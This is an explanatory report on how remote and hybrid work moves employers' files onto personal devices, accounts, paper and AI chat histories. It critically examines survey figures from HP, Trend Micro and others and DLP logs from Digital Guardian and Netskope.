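# Remote work, personal devices and the movement of work data to personal storage

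## How work files reach personal devices and accounts

When people work away from the office, or on computers and phones they own, some of their employer's files end up in places the employer does not control, such as home laptops, USB drives, private email accounts, printed pages and AI chatbot histories. People make most of these copies to get work done.

In an ordinary case, an accounts clerk is at home in the evening with a budget due the next morning. The approved way to reach the spreadsheet is through the company's virtual private network, an encrypted connection into the office network, but it keeps dropping and the help desk closed at five. A colleague emailed her the same spreadsheet that afternoon, so she forwards the message from her phone to her private address, opens the file on her own laptop, corrects two formulas and sends it back. The budget goes out on time, but one copy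 is now in her private mailbox and another is in the laptop's Downloads folder. Deleting them was never part of the task, so they are probably still there when she changes jobs two years later.

### Terms

Remote work means working away from the employer's premises all of the time, and hybrid work means doing so part of the time. US government sources call both "telework". A managed device is a computer or phone whose settings, software and security the employer controls. Every other device is unmanaged, even a private laptop that its owner updates every week. Personal storage is any storage that the employee controls and the employer does not, such as a home computer, a private cloud or email account, or paper at home. Security staff call the movement of data out of a system or device that the employer controls "egress".

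Bring your own device (BYOD) is a policy that lets staff use devices they own for work. The phrase dates to 2004, when the internet telephone company BroadVoice used it for a service that let businesses connect their own equipment. It came into common use in 2009, after Intel noticed more of its employees connecting their own smartphones, tablets and laptops to the company network. By 2011, the IT services firm Unisys and the software vendor Citrix were publicly discussing the trend. In many workplaces, formal programs came after staff had already started using their own devices, as employers such as IBM hoped to save money and gain some productivity. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted a BYOD policy in 2012, but many of its staff kept their government BlackBerrys, partly because they worried about the phone bill.

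Data loss prevention (DLP) software records, warns about or blocks the movement of files out of an employer's systems. It typically runs on work laptops and on the employer's mail and cloud services, and it records nothing on a home computer where it hasn't been installed. When someone attaches a file, uploads it or copies it to a USB drive, the software checks the file's label or searches its text for patterns such as credit card numbers, and then applies a rule.

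Mobile device management (MDM) software lets an employer set rules on a device and lock or wipe it. A server sends the commands, and a small program on the device carries them out. On an employee's own phone, MDM products usually keep work email and documents inside an encrypted container. The administrator can block copying text out of the container and, when the employee leaves, delete the container without affecting personal photos.

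A virtual desktop is a computer that runs on the employer's servers. It sends only its screen image to the user's device, which sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Work files stay on the server unless the administrator has switched on a shared clipboard, local printing or access to the user's own disk.

### The routes, and what each leaves behind

The simplest route is a download to a personal laptop. An employee signs in to work email through a browser and clicks an attachment, often just to read it, and the browser saves the file to disk. The file remains after she signs out, and a backup program may copy it to an external drive the same night. The employer's server records the download but nothing that happens to the file afterward.

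Taking a file home on a USB drive puts one copy on the drive and usually another on the home computer where the work continues. Unless the drive is encrypted, anyone who finds it can read the file. Deleting the file may not help much, because deletion often removes only its entry in the drive's index and leaves the contents until new data overwrites them. Many mail providers cap attachments at around 25 megabytes, while a cheap USB drive holds hundreds of gigabytes, enough for some sets of model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model).

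Home printing produces a paper copy that no administrator can wipe, and the pages go into a drawer or the household recycling. Printing can also leave electronic copies. The computer writes the print job to a temporary file, some printers store recent jobs in memory, and a printer that accepts jobs over the internet may send the document through the manufacturer's servers.

When an employee emails a work file to a private address, copies remain in the work account's sent folder and the private mailbox, and often on every phone and computer that synchronises with that mailbox. This route is among the better documented for the employer, because its mail server logs the sender, the recipient and usually the name of the attachment. The private copy can remain in the mailbox for a decade, protected by whatever password the employee chose.

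A private cloud folder, such as one on Dropbox or Google Drive, continuously copies whatever the employee puts in it to the provider's servers and to the other machines linked to the account, which may include a shared family computer. Providers also keep deleted files and earlier versions for some weeks. If the employee creates a sharing link, anyone who has it may be able to open the file until somebody cancels the link.

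Browser and phone synchronisation is different because the employee doesn't decide whether to copy each file. If she signs in to her private browser account on a work computer, the browser can copy her bookmarks, browsing history and saved passwords to that account, and from there to her computer at home. A work password copied this way can give access to many documents. Phones can also automatically copy a photo of a whiteboard to an employee's private photo library a few minutes after a meeting.

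When someone sends a work file to twelve colleagues through a private messaging app, copies can end up on all twelve phones. The app may also save images to each phone's gallery and include the conversation in its backup. Deleting the conversation on one phone doesn't remove the copies on the others. End-to-end encryption hides the messages from the employer's monitoring as well as from the company running the service.

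The newest route is a personal AI chat account. An employee might paste in a contract to get a summary, or upload a spreadsheet to find an error. The provider then stores the text on its servers in the account's history, along with the answers, which may repeat much of it. The account's terms and settings, which the employer doesn't control, determine how long the provider keeps the text and whether it may train models on it. Pasted text also has no file name, so a system that tracks only files won't detect it.

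### Access, copy and exposure

Access, copying and exposure are different events that are easily confused. Access happens when someone opens work data from a personal device. Copying happens when the data stays on that device, or in other personal storage, afterwards. Exposure begins when an outsider can reach the copy.

Having access to work data, keeping a copy of it and exposing it are different things. A ward manager who reads the staff rota through a virtual desktop on her own tablet has access, but keeps nothing after she closes the window. An engineer who downloads a design document to his own laptop has a copy, but it may not be exposed if the disk is encrypted, the software is up to date and nobody else uses the machine. A consultant who puts a client list in a cloud folder, forgetting that she once shared the folder by public link to show people holiday photos, has exposed the list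 even if no stranger ever opens it. Data is exposed when an outsider could reach it, whether or not anyone steals it.

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the next, and a little arithmetic makes the reason plain. Along the simplest path, the share of staff with an exposed copy equals the share who have access from a personal device, times the share of those who keep a copy, times the share of those whose copy an outsider can reach. Say a survey finds access at 60%. If the other two shares are 50% and 20%, then 6% of staff have an exposed copy. If they are 5% and 2%, the answer is 0.06%. The survey result is the same in both cases and the outcomes differ by a factor of a hundred. (All these numbers are invented.)

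Breach investigations can show that a path exists from a home computer to a company's data. They cannot show how often the same behavior leads to harm, because they start from exposures that did harm and do not count the people who did the same thing without harm. A data loss prevention (DLP) log can show that a file was transferred to a USB drive and when, but not whether the drive is now secure.

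The three events also do not always happen in order. An outsider who steals a synchronised work password can sign in to the employer's systems and take the original files, even if the employee never kept a file at home.

### How common remote work is

Published figures for remote work vary widely, mostly because they count different things. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) compared nine US surveys and datasets and found headline estimates for 2023 and 2024 from about 15% to 35% or more. Some surveys count people who never go to the office, some count people who split the week, and others count days or hours. When the researchers compared only the share of paid workdays worked from home, among employed people aged 20 to 64 above a minimum income, the range for 2024 narrowed to between 18% and 28%.

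The best official source for comparing work at home across the pandemic with one method is a telephone survey in which interviewers take people through the previous day activity by activity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2021) put the share of employed people who worked at home on days they worked at 22% in May to December 2019 and 42% in the same months of 2020, and the 2026 release (*American Time Use Survey*, 2026) put it at 35% for 2025. These counts are broad because they include people who only did half an hour of email after dinner. People who worked at home did so for an average of 3.6 hours a day in 2019 and 5.8 hours in 2020. The 2020 figure probably understates the peak because it leaves out the first weeks of lockdown, when interviewing had stopped.

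The usual research series is stricter and counts only full days of six hours or more. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *SWAA September 2026 Updates* that about 26% of paid days in the United States in July 2026 were worked from home. SWAA is their Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly online survey that began in May 2020. Monthly changes of a point or two mean little, because *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) lists values between 24.5% and 27.3% for the five months to March 2026.

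Researchers disagree about how steep the rise was. The survey's founders had joined its first reading, 61.5% in May 2020, to a figure of about 5% from other, older surveys, which implied a twelvefold jump. *Working from Home Has Increased More Modestly Than Many Believe* (2023), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, objects to that comparison. Using time diaries for both years, AEI put the share of days worked entirely at home at 6.7% in 2019 and 21.7% in 2022, which is still a little more than a threefold rise. AEI found an even smaller increase in percentage points using the Census Bureau's question on commuting, but Bloom and Davis reasonably replied that the question forces an all-or-nothing answer and so misses hybrid workers. AEI seems to be right on its main point, because the May 2020 reading was a share of people, whereas the current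 figures are shares of days, and the series now takes its own pre-pandemic value from the 2019 time diaries.

The split between remote and hybrid work may matter more for the movement of files than the total number of people who work from home, because a hybrid worker needs the same documents in two places. Among full-time US employees in the year to August 2026, Barrero and colleagues found 12% fully remote, 26% hybrid and 62% fully on site. They caution that their online sample may over-represent people who are comfortable with technology, and the official count of hybrid work is lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People at work by telework status and selected characteristics, 2025 Annual Averages* shows that 11.9% of all people at work teleworked for some of their hours and 10.5% for all of them. In March 2026, 22.6% of workers teleworked (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). In Great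 Britain, the Office for National Statistics (2025) classed 28% of workers as hybrid in the first three months of 2025.

Remote work is also concentrated in jobs that consist largely of handling documents and data. In June 2026, 52.5% of workers in financial activities teleworked, compared with 7.7% in leisure and hospitality and 3.9% in hotels and food service (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *52.5 percent of workers in financial activities teleworked in June 2026*, 2026). Barrero and colleagues find that about half of full-time employees with a university degree work from home at least one day a week. They also find that hybrid workers use generative AI the most and fully on-site workers the least, but their published figures do not separate company AI accounts from private ones.

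These figures also don't separate people working on a company laptop from people working on their own. They count where people work, so they don't show how many access work files from a personal device, let alone how many move them to personal storage. A fully remote employee with a well-managed company laptop may never use personal storage, while an office worker who emails a report to her private account to read on the train has already done so.

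## Surveys of people working from home

During 2020 and 2021, several companies paid for surveys of home workers' use of their own laptops, phones and printers. The sponsors sold computers, security software, gadget insurance and shredding services, so they all stood to benefit from alarming results. The surveys are still more direct evidence of the movement of files than any count of remote workers, because they covered devices and, in a few cases, documents.

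### Personal laptops, phones and printers

The highest figure comes from a press release by HP (2021), the computer and printer maker, which reports that 69% of respondents had used a personal laptop, printer or scanner for work "more often since the start of the pandemic". The polling firm YouGov surveyed 8,443 adults online between 17 and 25 March 2021 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Germany, Australia, Canada and Japan. All had been office workers and were working from home at least as much as before the pandemic. Of these respondents, 37% had opened work applications on a personal PC and 32% had used one to reach the main company network; 34% had used a home printer to scan documents and share them with colleagues and customers, and 21% had used one to save files to the company network.

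The full report, HP Wolf Security's *Blurred Lines and Blindspots*, gives the same 69% but omits the words "more often". Someone who worked on her own laptop every day in both 2019 and 2021 would count under the report's wording but not under the press release's, because her habits hadn't changed. Neither document prints the question YouGov asked. The category is very wide under either wording, since someone who scanned one signed form at home counts the same as someone who did his whole job on the family computer.

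The full report adds that only 5% had used a personal PC to save work documents, a figure missing from the press release. No other item in HP's list is about a file staying on a personal computer. About seven times as many respondents had opened work applications on a personal PC.

HP Wolf Security also asked what kinds of company data people were opening from home. Customer data and operational data were the most common, at 43% each, followed by financial and personnel records at 23% each. Trade secrets, product roadmaps and company plans were named by 13%. These answers cover work on company laptops as well as private ones, so they show what could end up in personal storage but provide little evidence of what did.

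In October 2021 HP published more results from the same YouGov sample in *Securing the growing hybrid workplace presents exponential threat landscape*. It reports that 45% of the office workers had bought equipment such as printers or PCs in the past year to help them work at home. The IT department had neither checked nor installed the new laptop or PC in 43% of cases, or the new printer in 50%. If those percentages refer to the buyers, as seems likely, at most about 19% of the whole sample (43% of 45%) had a new computer that IT had neither checked nor installed. That maximum assumes every buyer bought a computer. An unchecked laptop is an unmanaged device, but it may hold no work files.

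The security software company Trend Micro (2020) surveyed more than 13,000 remote workers in 27 countries and reported in September 2020 that 39% used personal devices to access corporate data, often through cloud services. This is close to HP's 37% for work applications on a personal PC, although Trend Micro also counted phones and tablets. It also reported that 36% of remote workers did not have basic password protection on all their personal devices. That 36% includes people with a locked laptop and an old unlocked tablet, even if the tablet has never held a work file.

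HP also paid for a survey of 1,100 IT managers in the same seven countries. The managers estimated that 53% of their workers used personal devices for work, and HP Wolf Security took the gap between this and the 69% as a sign that managers underestimate the practice. That may be true, but the managers were estimating for all their workers, while the 69% covers only people who worked at home and includes printers. 51% of the managers reported signs, within the previous year, that someone had reached company and customer data through a compromised personal device. This is the HP result closest to a measure of data exposure, but it counts managers who had seen any such case, so a single infected laptop in a company of ten thousand people is enough for a manager to be counted.

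### Confidential files on personal devices

The gadget insurer Protect Your Bubble surveyed more than 2,000 UK employees in a range of industries. According to the business news site TechRound, it asked whether they had downloaded commercially sensitive or confidential company files to any personal desktop, laptop, tablet or smartphone while working from home. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *One in five employees download commercially sensitive files onto personal devices* (October 2020) reports that nearly 20% said yes. Of those, 40% said the device lacked either a password or up-to-date security software, and 7% said it lacked both.

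In one of its summary points, TechRound reports this as 40% of employees working on such devices, omitting the condition that they had downloaded a confidential file. The correct figure for all employees in the survey is 40% of 20%, or about 8%. For devices with neither protection, it is 7% of 20%, or 1.4%.

The share of downloaders falls steeply with age, from almost 30% of people under 24 to just under 8% of those over 45, according to TechRound. Staff in IT and telecoms were slightly above average at 21.4%, although they presumably know the risks better than most. Healthcare workers had the worst-protected devices, with almost 20% of the downloaders among them having neither a password nor security software. But the survey of some 2,000 people included only about 400 downloaders across all industries, so the healthcare result may depend on a handful of people.

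Some of the people who downloaded a file will have deleted it the same evening, and PYB's results don't distinguish them from people who still had it a year later.

### Paper at home

Printing a work document creates another copy of it, and two shredding companies have surveyed people about what happened to those copies. In *Home-Workers Could be Breaching GDPR Rules When Printing Work Docs*, Paul reports on a survey by the British firm Go Shred of 1,001 adults who were working from home. (The GDPR, or General Data Protection Regulation, is a European law that Britain kept after leaving the EU.) Of those surveyed, 66% had printed work documents at home since lockdown began, at an average of five a week.

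Much of what people printed at home was routine. Out-Law News, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists meeting notes and agendas (42%), internal procedures and manuals (32%), contracts and commercial documents (30%) and expense forms (27%). But 20% of those who printed at home had printed confidential information about employees, such as payroll records, addresses and medical details.

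Many people still had their printouts at home. Out-Law News reports that 24% of those who had printed work documents had kept them because they planned to take them back to the office. theHRDIRECTOR, a trade magazine, reports that another 9% meant to dispose of them in some other way. Infosecurity Magazine's *66% of Workers Risk Breaching GDPR by Printing Work-Related Docs at Home* adds that 8% had no plans to dispose of them and 7% did not know how. If these answers don't overlap, 48% of the people who had printed documents still had them, or about a third of everyone in the survey. That is a larger share than PYB found for confidential downloads, though most of the printouts were probably not confidential.

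Go Shred also counted 24% as a risk because they shredded their documents at home and put the shreds in their own bin. This is weak evidence of exposure, since an outsider would have to collect the strips and piece them together. Go Shred also has a commercial interest in the finding because its business is collecting shredding.

Shred-it's *Safeguarding Confidential Information Wherever You Work* (2021) found that 75% of employees printed work documents when working from home. Of these, 49% used their own shredder, 15% kept the pages for disposal at work and 10% stored them in the home office. Another 16% recycled them and 8% put them in the trash, so 24% of those who printed, or 18% of all employees, threw out whole pages that anyone who opened the bin could read. Shred-it did not distinguish sensitive documents, such as payroll lists, from routine ones, such as meeting agendas.

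People also threw sensitive papers into general waste at the office. Quadient, a company that sells business mail and communication services, surveyed 1,001 UK office workers in April 2020, and 26% said they always or sometimes did this. Home working may therefore have moved a bad habit from the office to the home, where the employer has no control over who collects the waste. Some employers restricted home printing, and staff in Deloitte's *COVID-19 and the home office balancing cyber security and productivity* named this restriction as one of the main obstacles to working efficiently.

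### From 69% to 8%

Put in order, the device surveys show the share falling as the question gets narrower.

| What people said they had done | Share | Who answered | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a personal laptop, printer or scanner for work | 69% | HP: home-working office staff, seven countries, March 2021 | Access at most |
| Accessed corporate data on a personal device | 39% | Trend Micro: remote workers, 27 countries, 2020 | Access |
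| Opened work applications on a personal PC | 37% | HP: same sample as above | Access |
| Downloaded a confidential file to a personal device | About 20% | PYB, in TechRound: UK employees, 2020 | A copy |
| Downloaded one to a device without a password or current security software | About 8% | PYB: 40% of the 20% | A poorly protected copy |
| Saved work documents on a personal PC | 5% | HP Wolf Security: same sample as the 69% | A copy |

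In the table, the 8% of people who keep a confidential file on a weak device can be treated as a subset of the 20% who keep a confidential file, because PYB put both questions to the same people. The 20% should not be treated as a subset of the 69% who use a personal device. Dividing 20% by 69% would suggest that 29% of people who use their own equipment keep confidential files on it, which nobody has measured.

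The two figures don't form a funnel, because someone can be in PYB's 20% without being in HP's 69%. A British accountant who saves a client's tax return on her own phone is in PYB's group, but not in HP's unless she has also used her own laptop, printer or scanner for work. The surveys also covered different countries, and HP's results can vary widely by country. In its survey, 12% of British respondents said someone else had used their work computer in the past year, compared with 55% of Mexican respondents and 30% overall. HP's seven-country average is therefore a poor stand-in for Britain, the only country PYB surveyed.

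HP's figures do show the same narrowing within a single sample, from 69% to 37% to 5%, which is better evidence that access greatly exceeds copying. HP also found much less copying than PYB, even though it counted any work document and PYB counted only confidential ones. The difference could come from phones and tablets, which PYB included, or from HP's wording, "more often", which would leave out people who had always saved files at home. It could also come from the choice between "downloaded" and "saved", since many people who have clicked on an attachment would agree that they had downloaded it but not that they had saved it. If 40% of HP's 5% also had poorly protected devices, the combined share would be 2% instead of 8%.

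Neither number measures exposure, so the true share of people with an exposed copy could be lower or higher than 8%. PYB's survey counts a laptop with a strong password and an expired antivirus subscription as poorly protected, though a stranger may have no way into it. It counts a fully updated computer as protected even if the owner has put the file in a publicly shared folder.

### Reasons for caution

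All of these figures depend on what people noticed, remembered and were willing to admit. Browsers and phone backups create copies automatically, so people can honestly answer that they kept nothing when copies exist. They may also hesitate to tell a survey that they broke their employer's rules. Both effects lower the figures for copying. Vague wording such as "work activities" raises the figures for use, and online samples may do the same if they contain too many people who are comfortable with technology, as Barrero and colleagues warn about their own survey.

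The sponsors' influence shows most clearly in what they chose to publicise. HP launched a new line of security products on the day it released its findings. Its full report lists six uses of personal devices, but the press release omits the two least common, which were saving documents (5%) and sending documents from a phone to a home printer (7%). PYB's director used his survey to recommend insurance, and the article in SecurityBrief New Zealand gives most of its space to advice from a company that sells virtual private networks. None of this suggests that anyone invented numbers, and YouGov is an established pollster. But the most alarming results spread most widely, while the result most relevant to copying appeared only on page seven of a report.

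Another problem is that none of the company surveys collected data before 2020. In March 2021, HP asked people to compare their habits with those of a year or more earlier, so its results depend on memory. PYB and the shredding companies reported only what people did during the pandemic. PYB's 20% would be a modest rise if 15% of British employees already had confidential files on their own devices in 2019, but a tenfold rise if 2% did.

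### Official figures before and after 2020

An earlier UK government survey covered employers rather than staff. For the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2020* (2020), from what was then the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), Ipsos MORI telephoned a random sample of 1,348 businesses and 337 charities between October and December 2019. Among the businesses, 53% had staff who regularly used their own devices for work, compared with 44% a year earlier and 45% in 2016. Using personal devices for work was therefore already common in Britain before the Covid-19 pandemic.

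The next edition, DCMS's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2021* (2021), was the first after the pandemic began, and the share reporting use of personal devices had fallen to 47%. DCMS concluded that the pandemic had not necessarily caused a sustained rise in their use, but warned that employers might now know less about what their staff were doing at home. The same survey gives a reason to take this warning seriously, because the share of businesses that allowed access only from company-owned devices fell by five percentage points. Employers were therefore relaxing the rule while fewer of them reported personal device use.

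The flat trend doesn't contradict HP, because the survey counts businesses rather than workers. A firm where one salesman used his own laptop in 2019 and all forty staff used theirs in 2021 would answer yes in both years. Very small firms also weigh heavily in the total, so the total is weak evidence about the large firms that employ much of the office workforce.

In another UK government survey, 37% of businesses allowed staff to access the organisation's network or files from their own devices in the first wave and 36% in the second. Among charities, the figures were 59% and 54%. Organisations that allowed this were more likely to report a data security incident, and the association was clearest among charities. The researchers caution that this is a correlation. The comparison does not show that any of the incidents began on a personal device.

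The newest figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), part of a series now run by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities for it between August and December 2025. It found that 66% of businesses allowed access only from devices the organisation owned, up from 61% the year before, mostly because firms with fewer than ten staff had adopted the rule. Among charities the figure was 35%. The person in charge of cyber security, who in a small firm is often the owner, reported what the rule was. Only 33% of businesses monitored what users do, so many would have no way to find out whether staff follow it.

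Rules about the data itself are less common. DSIT found that 51% of businesses had rules for storing and moving personal data securely, meaning data about people such as customers and staff. Of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices to manage the risks, and 31% had no plans to introduce any.

Written policies on home working and personal devices are barely more common among UK businesses than they were in the first year of the pandemic. In 2021, 18% of businesses had a cyber security policy that covered the use of personal devices and 23% had one that covered home working, according to the UK government's *Businesses urged to act as two in five UK firms experience cyber attacks in the last year*. In the 2025/2026 survey, 36% had a formal cyber security policy. Of those policies, 58% covered personal devices (about 21% of all businesses), 68% covered remote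 or mobile working (about 24%) and 64% covered what staff may store on removable devices such as USB sticks (about 23%).

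## Logs of file movement before and after the 2020 lockdowns

Data loss prevention (DLP) software logs file movements, so unlike surveys, it doesn't rely on people's memories. Some employers were already running it in January 2020. In May 2020, Digital Guardian, which sells DLP software, published totals from its customers' computers for the weeks before and after the first lockdowns began.

### How a work computer records a copy

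Digital Guardian runs a small program, called an agent, on each work computer. The agent works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to use the disk, the network or a USB port. The agent can therefore apply the employer's rule before a copy goes ahead. The *Digital Guardian Technical Overview*, a white paper from Fortra, which now sells the product, lists options that include logging the copy silently, alerting the security team, asking the employee for a reason and blocking the copy. A hospital might only log patient records going to an insurer but block the same records going to a personal Gmail address. The agent can work without a connection to the company's servers, so it applies the rules at home too.

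When someone copies a file to a USB drive, Microsoft's software can record the user, the computer, the time, the file's name, size and location, the application that made the copy, and the drive's maker, model and serial number, according to *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention*. The software also stores hashes, which are short codes calculated from the file's contents, so the employer can recognise the file after someone renames it. Employers can also have the software save a copy of the file as evidence. For uploads, the web address is the most important detail. Google Cloud's *Collect Fortra Digital Guardian DLP (formerly Digital Guardian DLP) logs* shows that a Digital Guardian record has fields for the web address, the user, the destination path and whether the software blocked the action.

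These logs have gaps even on computers that run the agent. Microsoft's guide lists zip archives as a monitored file type on Windows but not on Macs, and it lists source code in C and Java but not in Python. An offline laptop still enforces its rules, but its records reach the employer only when it reconnects.

Agents send their records to central servers. Digital Guardian also runs the software for customers in its Managed Security Program, so it could take records from many employers, remove the identifying details and add up the volumes. An employer that kept its logs on its own servers could not easily have been included in these totals.

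### What Digital Guardian found

Digital Guardian's study covers 194 customers, according to Rosenblatt's *Data Loss Spikes Under COVID-19 Lockdowns* (2020). They included banks, healthcare organisations and business services firms, and more than 20% were manufacturers (EHS Today, *Staying Remote?*, 2020). The study compared January and February 2020 with 1 March to 15 April. For some results, the later period started instead on 11 March, the day the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

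The volume of data that employees copied to USB devices rose by 123%, and 74% of that data carried a label under the employer's own data rules. The total volume of data leaving by all routes, including email, cloud and USB, was 80% higher in the first month after the declaration, and more than half of that data carried a label. Cloud storage and USB devices made up 89% of the total. EHS Today gives the two increases as 122% and 79%, probably because of rounding.

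Digital Guardian calls data "classified" if it falls into a category the employer has defined. The company's software can assign a category based on a file's contents, the circumstances in which someone created or used it, or the employee's own choice. Employers usually label data because they consider it sensitive, but many labelling schemes also have a less sensitive category such as "internal". The press release doesn't break the 74% down by category, so it could include both a staff newsletter and a drug formula.

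StorageNewsletter's *Assessing Risk of Data* includes an extract from Digital Guardian's own article that gives the volumes behind the percentages. USB copies rose from an average of 99 terabytes (TB, a thousand gigabytes each) a month to 221 TB, and cloud uploads rose from 195 TB to 336 TB. If these are all monthly rates, they fit the other results well. Cloud and USB total 557 TB a month in the later period, and if that was 89% of total egress, the total was about 626 TB. Dividing by 1.8 gives about 348 TB a month before the pandemic, of which cloud and USB made up 294 TB. All other routes together then grew from about 54 TB to 69 TB a month, much less than either USB or cloud.

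If 74% of the 221 TB on USB devices was labelled, that is about 164 TB. For labelled data to exceed half of all egress, at least 37% of the data that left by other routes must also have been labelled. If "more than 50%" means only slightly more, files on USB drives may have been about twice as likely to be labelled as files that left by email or cloud.

Email looks unimportant in these results because they measure data volume. Most work emails are tiny compared with a video or a folder of engineering drawings, and a list of every employee's salary may take up less than a megabyte. The 89% that went to cloud storage and USB devices is a share of volume, and the share of copies, or of sensitive copies, could differ.

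### Checking the cloud figure

Accounts of the study differ on what the 336 TB figure measures. According to the StorageNewsletter extract, employees uploaded an average of 195 TB per month in January and February, and "that number jumped to 336TB in March and April". According to the press release, employees uploaded 336 TB between 11 March and 15 April, "a 72% increase from January and February combined". TechRadar's *Remote work could be putting sensitive corporate data at risk* repeats the press release's account and calls the 336 TB a total.

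The comparison in the press release can't be right as stated. January and February combined come to 390 TB, so 336 TB would be 14% less. Employees would have had to upload about 671 TB in those 36 days, nearly three times the earlier daily rate, for a 72% rise over the two months combined.

Daily rates are a fairer comparison because the periods differ in length. January and February 2020 had 60 days, so 390 TB is an average of 6.5 TB a day.

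| Meaning of the 336 TB | Uploads per day | Change from 6.5 TB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rate (30-day month) | 11.2 TB | Up 72% |
| Total for 11 March to 15 April (36 days) | 9.3 TB | Up 44% |
| Total for 1 March to 15 April (46 days) | 7.3 TB | Up 12% |

The company's own article supports reading 336 as a monthly rate, because "that number" refers back to an average per month. The 72% increase can't confirm this reading, because dividing 336 by 195 gives the same result even if 336 is a five-week total that an analyst mistakenly compared with a monthly average.

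Even the monthly reading is ambiguous, because the data stop halfway through April. If Digital Guardian counted March and half of April as one and a half months, employees uploaded 504 TB in 46 days, or 11 TB a day. If it added up everything since 1 March and divided by two, they uploaded 672 TB, or 14.6 TB a day, a rise of 125%. The second method would explain the odd wording of the press release, because 672 TB is 72% more than the total for January and February. But this is only a guess, and the dates in the release would still be wrong.

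The USB figures have the same ambiguity. If they are monthly rates, the increase from 99 TB to 221 TB is the reported 123%. If 221 TB was the total for the 36 days from 11 March, the daily rate rose by 86%, and if it was the total for all 46 days from 1 March, by 46%. On any of these readings, employees copied considerably more to USB devices, while the rise in cloud uploads could have been small.

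### Whose drive, how many people, and why

The press release warned that hundreds of terabytes of potentially sensitive data were now on USB drives in employees' homes. The volume is plausible, since 221 TB a month for a month and a half is about 330 TB. But a DLP log only records where a file went when it was copied, not where the drive was kept afterwards or whether the employee later deleted the file.

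The 123% figure also doesn't show whether the drives were private. An individual employer could often find out by checking a drive's serial number against a list of those it had issued, but a pooled total in terabytes doesn't identify the drives. If an IT department issued encrypted drives in March for staff to take files home, those copies would count in the 123% even though the data never reached personal storage. Cloud uploads are even harder to interpret. Many companies moved their shared files to cloud services that spring, and files uploaded to a company's own cloud account stay under its control. Digital Guardian wrote that remote employees were moving data by "unsanctioned means", but its published totals don't separate approved accounts from private ones.

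The number of people involved is also unknown. The press release describes the USB result as an increase in the volume of data, but EHS Today calls it a "122% increase in employees copying company data", as if the number of employees had more than doubled. One engineer who backs up a 500-gigabyte laptop adds as much to the total as half a million one-megabyte documents. The 221 TB a month averages about 1.1 TB for each of the 194 customers, so a few heavy users at each company could account for a large part of it. Some of the growth may have come from customers buying extra laptops for the lockdown and installing the agent on them, which would raise the total even if nobody copied more than before.

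Tim Bandos of Digital Guardian, who wrote the report, gave two different explanations for the copying within about two weeks. He told Rosenblatt that in uncertain times employees try to take sensitive data before a possible layoff, and that this had proved true in some cases. In EHS Today he described manufacturing staff syncing shared files to their own machines because they were now working from home. The second explanation probably covers far more of the data, since millions of people needed their files at home that month whether or not they feared for their jobs. If the software doesn't ask for a reason, the log of a copy is the same in both cases. Employers can set the software to ask for a reason and record the answer, but someone taking a client list to a new employer is unlikely to give that as the reason.

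The timing fits a link to home working, but only loosely. Netskope's *Remote Work Increasing Exponentially Due to COVID-19*, based on activity among users of its cloud security service, found that 27% of users worked remotely on an average weekday before the outbreak and 35% in the week to 13 March. Updates in the post's German edition, *Aufgrund von COVID-19 nimmt die Remote-Arbeit exponentiell zu*, reported a share just above 60% on 20 March and forecast that it would stay around two thirds through April. If Digital Guardian's customers followed a similar path, most of their staff were still in the office for the first two weeks of the later period. Those weeks would dilute any effect of home working, so the increase during the lockdown itself may have been larger than the published figure.

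Home broadband use provides a partly independent check on Digital Guardian's cloud figure. Zerto's *Issues and Help for Working at Home* cites the broadband analytics firm OpenVault, which found that the data people sent from home during business hours rose by 82.5% between January and 3 April 2020. This agrees with the direction of Digital Guardian's figure but only weakly supports its size, because OpenVault wasn't counting files and video calls also send a lot of data from home.

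The data end on 15 April, so they don't show whether the rise lasted. People who left the office in mid-March may have copied everything they needed once, and the volume would then have fallen back by summer. Or they may have kept copying files every week because their connection to the office network was slow. The comparison also doesn't include spring of an earlier year, so it can't separate the effect of the pandemic from any normal difference between January and April.

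Digital Guardian's customers are not typical employers. They had paid for DLP software and for a company to run it, presumably because they had data worth protecting. In a Bitglass survey of IT professionals reported by EHS Today, only 18% used DLP to secure remote work. Relying on these customers' logs could bias the result in either direction. Staff who know that their employer logs USB copies may copy less, but customers such as manufacturers and banks have more large or confidential files to copy than a restaurant chain does. Digital Guardian also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells DLP, and outsiders can't recalculate the totals because the logs are private.

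The study also reports a 62% increase in malicious activity by outside attackers, but the release doesn't connect any attack to a copied file, so it doesn't show that the USB copies were exposures. A copy can become an exposure through later steps that no agent records. *Beyond Data Loss Prevention*, a paper from the British security consultancy NCC Group, describes an employee of Europol, the EU's police agency, who put a 700-page terrorism report on a USB device. The files were later stored on a drive on the employee's home network, which was open to the internet without a password. A DLP log would have recorded the copy to the USB device but not the later move to the drive.

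### Private cloud and AI accounts since 2022

Later logs distinguish personal accounts from company ones, unlike the Digital Guardian totals. Most come from Netskope, whose software inspects traffic between employees and cloud services. Netskope's *Cloud and Threat Report* (2022) found that 15% of users uploaded data to personal apps or personal accounts on services their employer also used. Electronics Media reports that the figure in the 2026 edition was 31% of employees each month.

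That looks like a doubling, but the two editions may not cover the same apps or the same length of time, and Netskope's customers will have changed in between. Neither figure is comparable to the 72% from 2020, because Netskope counts people and Digital Guardian counted terabytes. The 31% is still better evidence of copying to personal storage than anything from 2020, since it specifically concerns uploads to private accounts. But it also counts an employee who sends holiday photos from a work laptop to her own cloud folder, so it doesn't show how many of the uploads were work files.

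Netskope also says that 60% of insider threat incidents involved personal cloud apps. This figure is a share of the cases its customers' systems flagged, so it doesn't measure how likely an upload is to cause harm.

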